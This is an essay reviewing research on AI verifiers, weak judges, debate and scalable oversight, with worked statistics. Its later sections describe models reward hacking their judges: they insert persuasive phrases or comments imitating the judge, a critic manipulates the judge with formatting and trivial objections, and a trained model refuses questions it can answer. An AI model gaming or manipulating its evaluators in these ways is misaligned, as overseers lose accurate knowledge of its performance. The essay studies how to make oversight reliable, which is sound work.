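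Rejecting right answers also does less harm when the solver can try again. A strict verifier that accepts only 60 percent of right answers and 10 percent of wrong ones raises accuracy to 90 percent. The solver needs an average of 2.5 attempts per question, up from 1.35 with the first verifier.

Lu and colleagues checked how well verifier gain predicts real improvements by running 144 pairs of solvers and verifiers with up to ten attempts per question. The predictions matched the results more closely with ten attempts than with three.

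### Models that check their own answers

The full study by Lu and colleagues covered 37 models on nine sets of questions, including mathematics, logic puzzles and factual knowledge. The main comparison used 21 models that had been through post-training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and reason through problems. Each model checked its own answers, answers from other models in its family (the same series in different sizes), and answers from other families. The gains were smallest when models checked their own answers and largest when they checked another family's.

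Models that were more accurate solvers tended to accept a larger share of their own wrong answers and of wrong answers from their own family. They tended to accept a slightly smaller share of wrong answers from other families. Similarly, after reasoning training, Qwen models gained less from checking their own answers and more from checking those of other families.

Lu and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that verifiers favour solutions that resemble their own. The researchers found that verifiers accepted more wrong answers from solvers whose written solutions were more like theirs. The second is that strong models already check their work while solving, which leaves little for another check by the same model to find. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96 percent of Qwen3's solutions and 73 percent of DeepSeek's, but in only 1 to 2 percent of those from Llama3 and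 Qwen2.5.

Gains may also be smaller simply because a strong solver makes fewer mistakes. Even a good verifier then has fewer to remove, and the solver's mistakes are probably on harder questions. Isolating the effect of a model checking its own work requires comparing how different verifiers treat the same wrong answers.

*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) did this with six fairly small models that answer questions about medical images. Every model judged wrong answers from all six without knowing which model had written them. Even after the researchers adjusted for some verifiers being more lenient and some models' errors being more convincing, each verifier was more likely to accept its own errors than the other models', with odds ratios between 2.3 and 8.5. At those ratios, a verifier that accepts half of the other models' wrong answers would accept about 70 to 90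 percent of comparable answers of its own, so the 85 percent in the earlier example is realistic.

When Jin and colleagues had a model answer questions about images again without seeing its earlier wrong answers, it made the same or a compatible mistake 79 percent of the time. A narrower check worked better, in which the model first identified a visible detail that would distinguish the original answer from an alternative, then looked for that detail in the image without seeing either answer. This caught 23.9 percent of the wrong answers the model had previously accepted, but also rejected 12.1 percent of the right ones.

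The value of self-checking also seems to depend on how carefully the model worked the first time. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and Codex GPT-5.5 review their own programs, with opposite results. The suggested explanation is that Codex, which spent 38.5 seconds on each task before review compared with Claude's 86.2, left more errors it could still catch. Training can also make a difference. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) found that small models became much more accurate at checking their own solutions after practising.

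### A different verifier or a stronger one

A verifier from another model family may help because it makes different mistakes, or because it is better. In *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger*, Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tested three small solvers on mathematics questions, with four attempts at each question. When the attempts gave different answers, a verifier examined them, and a fixed rule chose among those the verifier judged sound. If it judged none sound, the majority answer stood.

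With gpt-oss-120b, a much larger model, as the verifier, accuracy was 3.5 to 5.9 points higher than with majority voting, depending on the question set. When the solvers checked their own answers under the same rule, accuracy was 2.2 to 3.3 points lower, although the smallest loss could be due to chance.

Agrawal and colleagues attribute the difference to how much each verifier's approval should change the odds that an answer is right. On one set of questions, an answer that appeared three times out of four was right 77.8 percent of the time, and an answer that appeared once was right 9.7 percent. Approval would have to multiply the rare answer's odds by more than 32 to justify choosing it over the common one. The solvers' approval of their own answers multiplied the odds by only 1.6, while approval by gpt-oss-120b on the same kind of question multiplied them by 47.5.

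The experiment doesn't show which quality of the verifier mattered, since gpt-oss-120b differed from the solvers in family, size and reasoning training. The verifier also helped select half of the questions, though the gains were similar on the other half. The most important missing figure is gpt-oss-120b's accuracy when answering the questions itself. If that would have been higher than the combined system's accuracy, the only reason to use the small solvers would be to save money.

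### How well current models check code

Using a recent model as the verifier doesn't guarantee a useful gain. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), ten models each reviewed 2,180 pieces of code. Half of the pieces were wrong, and each wrong piece was paired with a correct one written by the same model. For every reviewer, β exceeded α by at most 0.15. Seven reviewers, including four Claude models, accepted 77 to 95 percent of the wrong code. The other three, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 and GPT-5.6, were stricter but rejected 41 to 58 percent of the correct code.

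If retries take little time or compute, a strict reviewer is more useful than a lenient one with the same β − α. For a solver that is right 60 percent of the time, a lenient reviewer with α = 0.05 and β = 0.20 raises accuracy to 64 percent. A strict one with α = 0.50 and β = 0.65 raises it to 68 percent but requires about twice as many attempts.

Reviewers can do much better on simple programs. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) reports a small test in which a coding agent that was allowed to run code accepted none of 157 faulty programs and rejected 26 of 143 correct ones (18 percent). Running code may not explain the agent's accuracy, because in nearly all the sessions where it ran anything, it ran its own corrected version instead of the program under review.

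A model can also write a program to do the checking. In *VerifierBench*, GPT-6 Astra wrote the best programs of the 19 models, accepting 67.4 percent of correct solutions and rejecting 94.6 percent of wrong ones. All 19 models' programs were better at rejecting wrong solutions than at accepting correct ones. That would suit resampling, but some programs, as described earlier, reject every solution, so no number of new attempts will produce one that passes.

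### Questions the solver rarely gets right

The first verifier in this section barely helps on a question that the solver gets right only 5 percent of the time. Out of 1,000 attempts, it accepts 45 right answers and 475 wrong ones, so only about 9 percent of the accepted answers are correct. With more attempts, the verifier is more likely to accept at least one answer, but an accepted answer still has only about a 9 percent chance of being correct. For half of the accepted answers to be correct, the verifier would have to accept only about 4.7 percent of wrong answers instead of 50 percent.

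An average over all questions hides this problem. Suppose the solver has a 95 percent chance of answering each easy question correctly and a 25 percent chance on each hard one, and there are equal numbers of both. Its average accuracy is still 60 percent, but the verifier rejects more answers to hard questions, so those make up most of the retries:

| Attempt | Questions still open | Accuracy of answers accepted on this attempt |
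|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 73% |
| 2 | 26% | 56% |
| 3 | 9% | 44% |

If the solver keeps trying until the verifier accepts an answer to every question, 67 percent of the final answers are right, compared with 73 percent if every question were equally hard. In the extreme case, the solver always gets the same 60 percent of questions right and the rest wrong. Every question still eventually gets an accepted answer, so accuracy stays at 60 percent, as it would be without a verifier.

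In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) showed that wrong acceptances limit what resampling can achieve. They had models write short programs, accepted any that passed a standard set of tests, and then used a much larger set of tests to find out which were correct. For some weaker models, the accepted programs were correct less often than programs GPT-4o wrote in a single attempt. No number of retries would let those models catch up, because retrying doesn't make an accepted program more likely to be correct.

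They also asked how many attempts are worthwhile if a wrong program does harm. When a correct program was worth 1 and a wrong one −4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models, even if making attempts used no resources. The table above shows why a limit can help. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, an attempt is worthwhile only if more than half of the answers accepted on that attempt are right, so the solver should stop after two attempts. If a wrong answer does four times as much harm, more than 80 percent must be right, so the solver shouldn't answer at all.

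As the number of attempts increased, wrong acceptances rose sharply for Llama-3.1-70B but much more gradually for the Code Llama models. Stroebl and colleagues couldn't explain the difference.

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (October 2026) turns the argument into a formula. For a single question, the chance of ending up with a correct answer after at most N attempts is

p(1 − α)/s × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

The first part of the formula is the accuracy of accepted answers, which is the highest value the result can reach, and the second is the chance that the verifier accepts any answer. To predict the result for a set of questions, one has to apply the formula to each question and average the results. The paper shows why this matters with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which gets 27 percent of its attempts at a set of 128 mathematics problems right. If all the problems were equally hard, it would solve 96 percent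 of them at least once in ten attempts. It solves only 61 percent, because it almost never solves 44 of them.

The two papers seem to disagree about which solvers are more likely to fool a verifier because they measure different things. Stroebl and colleagues found that a larger share of weaker models' *accepted* programs were wrong. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* found that tests accepted a larger share of stronger models' *wrong* programs, from 1.5 percent for Vicuna-7B to 31 percent for GPT-4o. These findings can both be true because strong models write fewer wrong programs. If a strong model is right 90 percent of the time, a weak one is right 10 percent of the time, and the tests accept every correct program, then at those acceptance rates about 3 percent of the strong model's accepted programs would be wrong, compared with about 12 percent of the weak model's. Because tests may accept more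 of a stronger model's wrong programs, β measured with one solver may be too high for a better one.

The less often the solver succeeds, the lower the verifier's false acceptance rate must be. In *Give Up to Get More*, Bae (2026) studied how to divide a fixed number of attempts among questions that solvers got right only 1 to 9 percent of the time. With a perfect verifier, concentrating the attempts on questions that a related model had solved increased the share solved by up to 14 percentage points. A verifier that accepted 2 percent of wrong answers reduced this advantage by about 40 percent, and one that accepted 5 percent almost eliminated it. At the 5 percent rate, a verifier has a 56 percent chance of accepting at least one wrong answer in 16 attempts at a question the solver never gets right. Rejecting 20 percent of right answers made almost no difference.

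### Asking the same verifier again

Calling the verifier several times is likely to reduce false acceptances less than independent checks would. Every call examines the same answer with the same model, so a wrong answer that passes once is likely to pass again. If the calls were independent, requiring the first verifier to accept an answer three times in a row would raise accuracy from 73 to 90 percent. But if half the wrong answers always pass and the other half never do, β is 0.5 regardless of the number of calls.

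Repeated calls do help when the verifier wavers over wrong answers. Watts and Sokol, in *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, used a mathematics problem on which GPT-4o-mini gave a wrong answer 62 percent of the time after a user insisted on one. The same model checked each answer six times, and the solver tried again if too few checks approved. This reduced wrong answers to 15.6 percent, at 6.6 times the cost of a single unchecked answer. (The paper gives the requirement as four approvals, but its predictions match a requirement of three.)

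A single check approved 73 percent of right answers and 21 percent of wrong ones. Watts and Sokol estimate that each tenfold reduction in errors would add 3.8 times the cost of an unchecked answer if all wrong answers were equally easy to catch, and 9.9 times if some were more convincing than others. Their proof that errors can be made arbitrarily rare requires some right answer to have a higher approval rate than every wrong one. If a wrong answer has the highest approval rate, stricter voting eventually selects it.

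Taking a majority of the verifier's calls can make the accepted answers less accurate. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* assigns each answer its own chance of approval on any one call. A majority of many calls then accepts nearly every answer whose chance is above one half and rejects nearly every answer whose chance is below it. Suppose 60 percent of wrong answers have a 75 percent chance of approval, and the rest have a 5 percent chance. One call accepts 47 percent of wrong answers, but a majority of very many calls accepts 60 percent. Suppose also that every call accepts the same 90 percent of right answers, so extra calls don't change how many right answers are accepted. If the solver is right 40 percent of the time, the accuracy of accepted answers falls from 56 percent with one call to 50 percent with the majority.

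Voting lowers accuracy exactly when it multiplies the acceptance rate of wrong answers by more than that of right ones. If every right answer in the example instead had a 60 percent chance of approval on each vote, the majority of many votes would accept all of them, and accuracy would rise from 46 to 53 percent even though more wrong answers would also be accepted.

The paper tested this with eight language models, choosing one at random for each call. On mathematics problems, going from one call to nine raised the acceptance rate from 50.7 to 53.4 percent for wrong answers and from 93.1 to 95.5 percent for right answers. The increase was proportionally larger for wrong answers, but final accuracy barely changed. A third of the wrong answers had each been accepted by at least six of the eight models, so more calls did little to get those answers rejected. On difficult science questions,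 nine calls reduced the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised the system's accuracy by up to 4.8 percentage points.

Eight models disagree with each other more than one model disagrees with itself, so calling a single verifier repeatedly may help less than calling several different ones. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), averaging sixteen scores from one verifier raised its accuracy from 74.7 to 77.5 percent, and most of the gain came from the first few calls. In a test on legal documents, *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) found that Gemini 3.5 Flash gave the same answer all twelve times on each of 30 items, so voting among those answers could not have changed any decision. Calling a verifier a few times on each of a sample of past answers can cheaply show whether its verdicts vary enough for voting to matter.

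## Several weak evaluators judging a stronger system

Scalable oversight is the study of how weaker judges, human or machine, can reliably supervise more capable AI systems. The judges may estimate a system's accuracy, decide which of its answers to accept, or train it to do better. The formulas for α and β still apply, but the errors the judges need to find are different when the system is stronger.

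Suppose a system answers 1,000 questions and makes 200 errors, of which 150 are simple slips and 50 are subtle mistakes. An evaluator catches 90 percent of the slips and 10 percent of the subtle mistakes, so β is 0.70. It also rejects 30 percent of the right answers, so α is 0.30. A newer system makes 10 slips and the same 50 subtle mistakes. The evaluator now catches 14 of the 60 errors, and β drops to 0.23. Because β is now below α, keeping only the approved answers lowers accuracy from 94.0 to 93.5 percent, although the evaluator has not changed.

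A β measured on an ordinary mix of cases can therefore be misleading. The value for subtle mistakes matters most and is the hardest to measure. Estimating a β of 0.1 with a standard error of 0.03 requires identifying 100 subtle mistakes. If 5 percent of the system's answers contain one, someone has to check about 2,000 answers to find them, and few people may be able to do that.

### Specialists who can only rule answers out

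Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama propose partitioned human supervision, a method for questions that no single expert can answer. Each possible answer belongs to a different specialist's field. For each question, the overseer picks a specialist at random and asks only whether the correct answer lies in that person's field. A yes identifies the correct answer, and a no rules out one option.

Because the choice of specialist is random, each wrong option is equally likely to be the one ruled out, as the estimate of accuracy described earlier requires. With K options, if the system's answers avoid a share q̂ of the exclusions, its accuracy A is

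A = (K − 1)q̂ − (K − 2)

On four-option questions, specialists say yes about a quarter of the time, so 400 questions yield about 100 full labels and 300 exclusions. If the system's accuracy is 0.7, 3.86 exclusions are as informative as one full label, so the 300 exclusions are worth about 78 labels. Yin and colleagues combine the estimates from the labels and the exclusions, giving more weight to the one with the smaller variance, and the result is as precise as an estimate from about 178 full labels. The method is much less efficient when questions have many options and the system is inaccurate. With 16 options and an accuracy of 0.2, 71 exclusions are needed to match one full label.

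The researchers first tested the method on exam questions with known answers. For OpenAI's GPT-5 nano on medical licensing questions, 300 exclusions gave an average accuracy estimate of 92.67 percent, compared with 92.66 percent from the full answer key. On MMLU-Pro, a broader exam with more options per question, the average estimate was 77.0 percent and the true accuracy was 78.0 percent, but the standard deviation over three runs was 12.5 points. Combining exclusions with 300 full labels reduced it to 1.6 points.

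They also tried tasks that real specialists might divide among themselves, such as sorting 3,269 Japanese company reports into 16 industries. The system's estimated accuracy was 26.6 percent using exclusions alone, 21.7 percent using full labels and 22.6 percent using both, with typical standard errors of 5.9, 2.9 and 2.6 points, respectively.

In a third experiment, the estimates guided two programs that search automatically for better ways to organise calls to a language model. The resulting systems beat several hand-designed ones on science questions, maths questions and medical abstracts. Exclusions evidently gave the search a useful signal, but the experiment doesn't show how much better full labels would have been. The researchers ran each search separately with q̂ and with the corrected estimate, and reported the better result.

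The researchers used no real specialists. They generated the exclusions from answer keys, so every exclusion was correct, and left the study of mistaken or biased specialists to later work.

### When specialists rule out the right answer

The formula has a simple extension to fallible specialists, which is not in the original paper. Let e be the share of exclusions that rule out the right answer, and suppose these mistakes are unrelated to whether the system is right. The system can then pick an excluded option in two ways. Either the system is right and the specialist is wrong, with probability Ae, or the system is wrong and lands on an option that the specialist correctly excluded, with probability (1 − A)(1 − e)/(K − 1). The two add up to 1 − q̂, and solving for A gives

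A = ((1 − e) − (K − 1)(1 − q̂)) / (1 − eK)

Suppose there are four options, the true accuracy is 0.7 and e is 0.05. The system then picks the excluded option 13 percent of the time. The original formula gives an accuracy of 0.61, while the extended one gives the correct 0.7.

Ignoring e shifts the estimate by e(1 − KA), so the better the system, the more the original formula underrates it. In this example, a perfect system would appear 85 percent accurate.

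The extended formula fails at e = 1/K, the error rate of excluding one of K answers at random, because it divides by zero. The system then picks the excluded option with probability 1/K however accurate it is, so the exclusions give no information about A. The estimate becomes unreliable well before e reaches 1/K, because dividing by 1 − eK magnifies any sampling error in q̂. With four options, the magnification is 1.25 at e = 0.05 and 5 at e = 0.2. The estimate also requires a fairly exact value of e. Using 0.02 when the true value is 0.05 would give an estimated accuracy of 0.64 instead of 0.7.

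Shared errors distort the accuracy estimate more. Suppose the specialists still rule out the right answer 5 percent of the time, but only on questions that the system also gets wrong. The system then picks the excluded option just 8.3 percent of the time. The original formula puts the system's accuracy at 0.75 and the extended one puts it at 0.875, when the true accuracy is 0.7. Before correcting for the specialists' errors, an overseer needs to know whether the specialists and the system err on the same questions.

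### Evaluators that resemble the system

An evaluator that shares a system's mistakes will tend to approve them, and so overrate the system. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested for this effect by having nine language models judge 39 models. The models answered 8,707 exam questions twice, once as multiple choice and once in their own words. The researchers used the multiple-choice answers to measure how similar each model's mistakes were to each judge's. The judges then marked the written answers without seeing the correct ones.

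They measured similarity by comparing how often two models agree with how often they would agree if their errors were independent:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

For two equally accurate models that give definite answers to yes-or-no questions, this measure equals φ. With more than two options, two wrong models count as agreeing only if they choose the same wrong answer, and the measure also uses the probability each model gives to every option.

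All nine judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them. Accuracy explains part of this, because accurate models tend to agree with a good judge. But after the researchers adjusted for accuracy, the correlation between similarity and marks was still between 0.35 and 0.65. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 percent of the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67 percent of Llama-3.1-70B's. Yet the Llama model had done better on the multiple-choice version, scoring 51 percent to the small Qwen model's 41 percent.

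Goel and colleagues also studied training in which a small model labels examples and a larger one learns from the labels. The larger model often outperforms its supervisor, which is called weak-to-strong generalisation. Over 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks, the larger models started at 75.1 percent accuracy and gained 7.4 points, although their supervisors were only 4.1 points above that starting accuracy. The gain was larger on tasks where the two models made different mistakes. Its correlation with the models' similarity was −0.85, or −0.35 after adjusting for the difference in accuracy.

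Some of this gain came from knowledge that only the supervisor had. The supervisor correctly answered some questions that the larger model got wrong even after training on the true answers. When the larger model was trained on the supervisor's labels instead, it got 42 percent of those questions right.

These results are correlations. Showing that similarity is the cause would require making a model less similar to another without making it less capable, which Goel and colleagues describe as an open problem. They also found that, among 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers.

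Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) found in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* that choosing evaluators from different model families helps less than one might expect. They had pairs of models judge the same true and false claims, and read each model's verdict from its internal activity instead of its written answer. Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent, and with another way of reading the verdicts it rose from 8.4 to 8.9 percent.

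The joint table shows why the effect is so small. If two evaluators each accept 20 percent of false claims, both accept the same false claim 9.8 percent of the time at a correlation of 0.36 and 8.2 percent at 0.26. If each accepts only 15 percent, the joint rate is 6.8 percent even at the higher correlation. A modest improvement in accuracy can therefore reduce shared errors more than a change of family. Different kinds of AI judge don't necessarily make different mistakes either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* found that the errors of decision models and language models remained correlated after a switch to each vendor's higher tier.

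### Finding shared errors without an answer key

Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They gave each evaluator two claims of which exactly one must be true, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. An evaluator that accepts both is wrong about one of them. If two evaluators each accept both claims, they have made the same error.

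Counting these cases gives a minimum for the rate of shared errors. Suppose two evaluators judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in 10, and in 6 of those they also accept the true one. The check reveals those 6 errors but misses the other 4, where the evaluators reject the true claim and so are consistent. After the researchers corrected for models' tendency to say yes, the check revealed between 30 and 78 percent of the shared errors in written verdicts. The check cannot reveal any errors by an evaluator that always answers consistently.

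Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that some outside information of this kind is necessary. If every evaluator overrates a response by the same amount, their scores are the same as they would be if the response were that much better. The outside information comes from logic in the consistency check and from people in the specialists' exclusions.

### A critic for the judge

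A second judge can also give the first one a reason to reconsider. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed that AI systems could debate each other in front of a weaker judge, who might be able to check objections they couldn't find themselves. Early tests gave mixed results. In the 2024 paper *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and others compared debate with simpler methods on many tasks and found that its benefits were clearer when only the debaters had the evidence than when the judge could see it too.

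*When does debate help a weak judge?*, by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, reports experiments from 2026 in which the judge could see everything. The experiments used five pairs of models, each with a stronger debater and a weaker judge, on programming tasks and visual logic puzzles. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, the debater answered and then defended its own answer. In a debate, a second copy of the debater also decided whether the answer was right and argued for its view.

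With three of the pairs, debate improved the judge's score by 14 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to right and wrong answers. With the other two, it made no clear difference. Most of the benefit came from the critic's first message. When the researchers removed the later rebuttals, the three successful judges gave the same verdict in 94 to 99 percent of cases.

One programming task asked for a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to s. The debater's program rejected a request only if s was less than n, but the smallest possible total is 2n − 1. Without a critic, the judge retraced the sample cases and accepted the program. The critic pointed out the correct minimum and suggested trying n = 3 and s = 3. With one small calculation, the judge confirmed that the total must be at least 5, and it rejected the program without having to solve the task.

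A critic helps only if it is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checks what it says. In the two unsuccessful pairs, the critics were hardly better than the judges, and the judges checked less when a critic was present. One of these judges, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, did real checking for 82 percent of its correct verdicts in consultancies but only 31 percent in debates. In one case, a critic correctly objected that a program failed when n = 0. The judge dismissed the objection, falsely claiming that the program had a special rule for zero.

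Debate mostly helped by making judges accept fewer wrong answers, which raises β. The size of the benefit is less certain, because for one successful pair it shrank when the researchers gave the judge a simpler prompt. Their original prompt had made the judge unusually bad at consultancies. Elasky and colleagues recommend testing both debate and consultancy on a small set of labelled cases before using debate on a new kind of task.

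### Weak critics

A weak model can also criticise a stronger model's answer without deciding whether that answer is acceptable. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, had Microsoft's Phi-4 answer a question, read a critique from a model about a quarter of its size, and revise its answer. Accuracy with one attempt rose from 61.6 to 72.1 percent on a test of following instructions, but only from 50.5 to 52.0 percent on graduate-level science questions.

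Part of the gain may come from having a second try. When Phi-4 made 16 attempts at each instruction task, at least one succeeded on 77.8 percent of tasks without critiques and on 90.8 percent with them. The figure was still 88.0 percent when the researchers used critiques that had previously turned a right answer into a wrong one, wherever they could find any. On the science questions, these bad critiques removed the whole benefit. Having Phi-4 revise its answers without any critique would have separated the effect of a second try from the effect of the critiques.

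Jin and colleagues then trained strong models to answer as they would after reading a helpful critique. This improved the models over several rounds, but the researchers kept only critiques that led to a correct answer, so they had to know the correct answers. The method therefore still needs labels for questions that the overseers can't answer themselves.

### How training selects for shared errors

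A system that learns from its evaluators' verdicts makes fewer of the errors they catch but keeps making the ones they all miss.

Suppose a panel approves 90 percent of right answers (α = 0.1), 20 percent of ordinary wrong answers, and every wrong answer of one rare kind that fools all its members. At first, 60 percent of the system's answers are right, 38 percent are ordinary errors and 2 percent are the rare kind. In a simple model of training, each kind of answer becomes more or less common in proportion to how often the panel approves it:

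| Rounds of training | Right answers | Answers approved | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0% | 63.6% | 0.76 |
| 1 | 84.9% | 81.9% | 0.63 |
| 4 | 95.0% | 90.4% | 0.02 |
| 20 | 78.5% | 92.2% | 0.00 |
| 40 | 30.7% | 96.9% | 0.00 |

Accuracy rises as long as β is above α. By the fourth round, nearly all the remaining errors are of the rare kind, so β has fallen almost to zero even though the evaluators haven't changed. From then on, those errors gradually replace right answers. The approval rate rises throughout, so anyone watching only that rate would think the system was still improving. Adding evaluators would prevent the decline only if they rejected errors of that kind.

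*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026) reports a similar rise and fall. The researchers trained a small model on grade-school maths and rewarded it when an evaluator thought its answer was correct. Accuracy rose from about 30 percent to more than 90 percent. When training continued for much longer, accuracy fell sharply while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to add phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". Averaging the verdicts of four different evaluators made the reward smoother, but accuracy still collapsed.

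These learned errors can mislead judges that played no part in the training. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) describes a small model that learned from its own judgments of maths answers. Its pass rate rose from 72 to 94 percent, but the share of its answers that were correct stayed at about 20 percent. After the training, a Llama judge accepted 57 percent of the errors, up from 48 percent, and a Gemma judge accepted 92 percent, up from 76 percent. An outside evaluator may therefore fail to notice that training has gone wrong.

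Better evaluators limit the damage. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two very small models against various fixed judges. When the smaller model trained against a 3-billion-parameter judge, the judge's approval rate rose from 57 to 91 percent while the model's accuracy fell from 33 to 25 percent. With a 7-billion-parameter judge from the same family, approval rose only from 47 to 58 percent and accuracy stayed at 33 percent.

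Across 12 combinations, judges that started out better at telling right answers from wrong ones were fooled less in the end. Wang found no evidence that the difference in ability between judge and system had a separate effect, but 12 combinations were too few to rule one out. Nearly all the judges were larger than the models they trained, so the experiment provides little evidence about evaluators weaker than the system.

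### When evaluators share a doubt

Evaluators can also share false exclusions. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained two small models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". In one experiment, the 750 training questions included 12 about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia, that the model answered correctly. The judge rejected 11 of these answers. On questions outside the training set, the trained model refused to name 98 percent of the former states' capitals it had previously known.

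The model still knew most of the answers. When the researchers prevented it from saying "I don't know", it gave the right capital for 94 percent of the questions it had refused. A separate test with a more lenient grader showed that the 12 verdicts were enough to cause the refusals. When the researchers changed only those verdicts from approvals to rejections, refusals rose from 5 to 90 percent.

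A majority vote of five judges caused nearly the same loss because the judges had the same doubts. Overall accuracy and the overall rate of "I don't know" would not have revealed the problem, so an overseer has to measure α separately for different kinds of question.

Yue and Vance found that approving an individual wrong answer mostly affected only that question, but the form of an answer did carry over. When a grader favoured long answers, the model gave longer answers to new questions in all eight runs. This suggests that shared errors do the most harm when they follow a pattern, such as a bias towards confident phrases or against one category of question.

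### Choosing the highest-scoring answer

An overseer can also select for errors without training anything, by generating many answers and keeping the one with the highest average score. The winner is likely to be an answer that the panel overrates. Afrin and Shihab show that, under certain assumptions about how large the errors can be, the expected overrating is at most

√(2v ln N)

where N is the number of candidate answers and v is the variance of the panel's average error. This variance is a single judge's error variance divided by the panel's effective number of votes. If the judges' errors have a correlation of 0.39, five judges reduce the limit by 28 percent compared with one, and an unlimited number reduce it by only 38 percent. The limit also keeps growing as the overseer considers more candidates.

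In a small test with maths problems, five evaluators chose a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than single evaluators, and their scores were less inflated. More sophisticated ways of weighting the evaluators were not clearly better than a plain average.

### Training the critic alongside the system

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tried to keep a judge reliable during training by adding a critic that learns too. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, they trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition maths, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. In the debate version, the model solved a problem as Alice and criticised the solution as Bob. The judge voted eight times on whether Alice's answer was correct. Alice's reward was the share of votes in favour, and Bob's was the share against.

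| Source of reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Debate recovered 2.1 points of the 4.7-point gap between training with the judge alone and training with the true answers, or about 45 percent. The more useful result may be that accuracy with debate stayed near its peak as training continued, while accuracy with the judge alone peaked and then fell. Someone without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so they can't know to stop training there.

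When trained with the judge alone, Alice learned to insert comments that imitated the judge or the critic. About 90 percent of solutions contained such comments by the time training was 30 percent complete. The judge's explanations shrank from 3,000 to 500 words and became more superficial. Training with a critic prevented this behaviour. In preliminary experiments, a critic that did not learn worked no better than the judge alone, which suggests that the critic has to keep learning as the system makes new mistakes.

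The critic, Bob, also learned to manipulate the judge by using capital letters and bold type and by pointing out trivial ambiguities in the problems. In preliminary experiments without a length limit on critiques, Bob won almost every debate and accuracy collapsed. The researchers solved this by limiting critiques to 150 words, but a critique that short may not be able to explain a subtle mistake.

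A critic alone protected the judge less well when the judge was weakened by removing its hidden reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. Letting Alice reply to the critic brought accuracy almost back to the level that the normal judge achieved with a critic. Rebuttals had made no difference in the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, but those experiments did not train the models.

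### How far weak evaluators can go

Optimists expect each generation of AI systems to help supervise the next. A judge who can't assess a whole solution may still be able to check one specific objection, and a stronger system can supply that objection. The successful debates support this view, and DeepMind's results suggest the approach can work during training.

Sceptics can reply that the evidence comes mostly from mathematics, code and logic puzzles, where an objection is either right or wrong. On a question such as whether a research plan is sensible, a judge may find it harder to tell a sound objection from a persuasive one. Kenton and colleagues found that even in mathematics, a critic rewarded for convincing the judge of the truth learned only slowly, although it could learn to recognise correct solutions itself.

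People also have difficulty improving on a stronger system's answers. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, asked 192 people difficult questions that GPT-4 answered correctly 75 percent of the time, and let them discuss each question with it. To do better than always accepting GPT-4's answer, a person would have to be more than three times as likely to overrule a wrong answer as a right one. Showing people arguments for both answers helped when GPT-4 was wrong, but gave no overall advantage. In a second study, people became more confident in GPT-4's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong.

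Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people working with a language model had done better than either alone. They concluded that the people probably did well partly because they knew things the model didn't. This advantage will shrink as models learn more.

The main sceptical argument is that sufficiently strong training will exploit any fixed evaluator. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, two of the DeepMind researchers, propose this themselves in a blog post with the same title as their paper. They hypothesise that this holds however intelligent the evaluator is, unless something else in the training process prevents the exploitation. In their experiments, the critic was the component meant to prevent it.

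A small number of true answers may also help. When Rentschler and Roberts showed the evaluator the correct answer for 10 percent of the training problems, accuracy no longer collapsed. With only 1 percent, it declined slightly. This is the optimists' best evidence that a few labels can help a lot. But those labels covered the same kind of grade-school problem as the rest of the training set. If experts can label only the easy questions, the system could still learn errors that fool the evaluators on the hard ones.

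Specialists could help measure that risk by ruling out options. An overseer could further extend the method of Yin and colleagues by applying their formula only to hard questions on which the panel approved the system's answer. Suppose specialists rule out one option on each of 900 such questions, each with four options, and the system's answers avoid the excluded option 95 percent of the time. The approved answers would then be about 85 percent accurate, with a standard error of about 2 points. If the specialists are sometimes wrong on the same questions as the system, the true accuracy could be lower.
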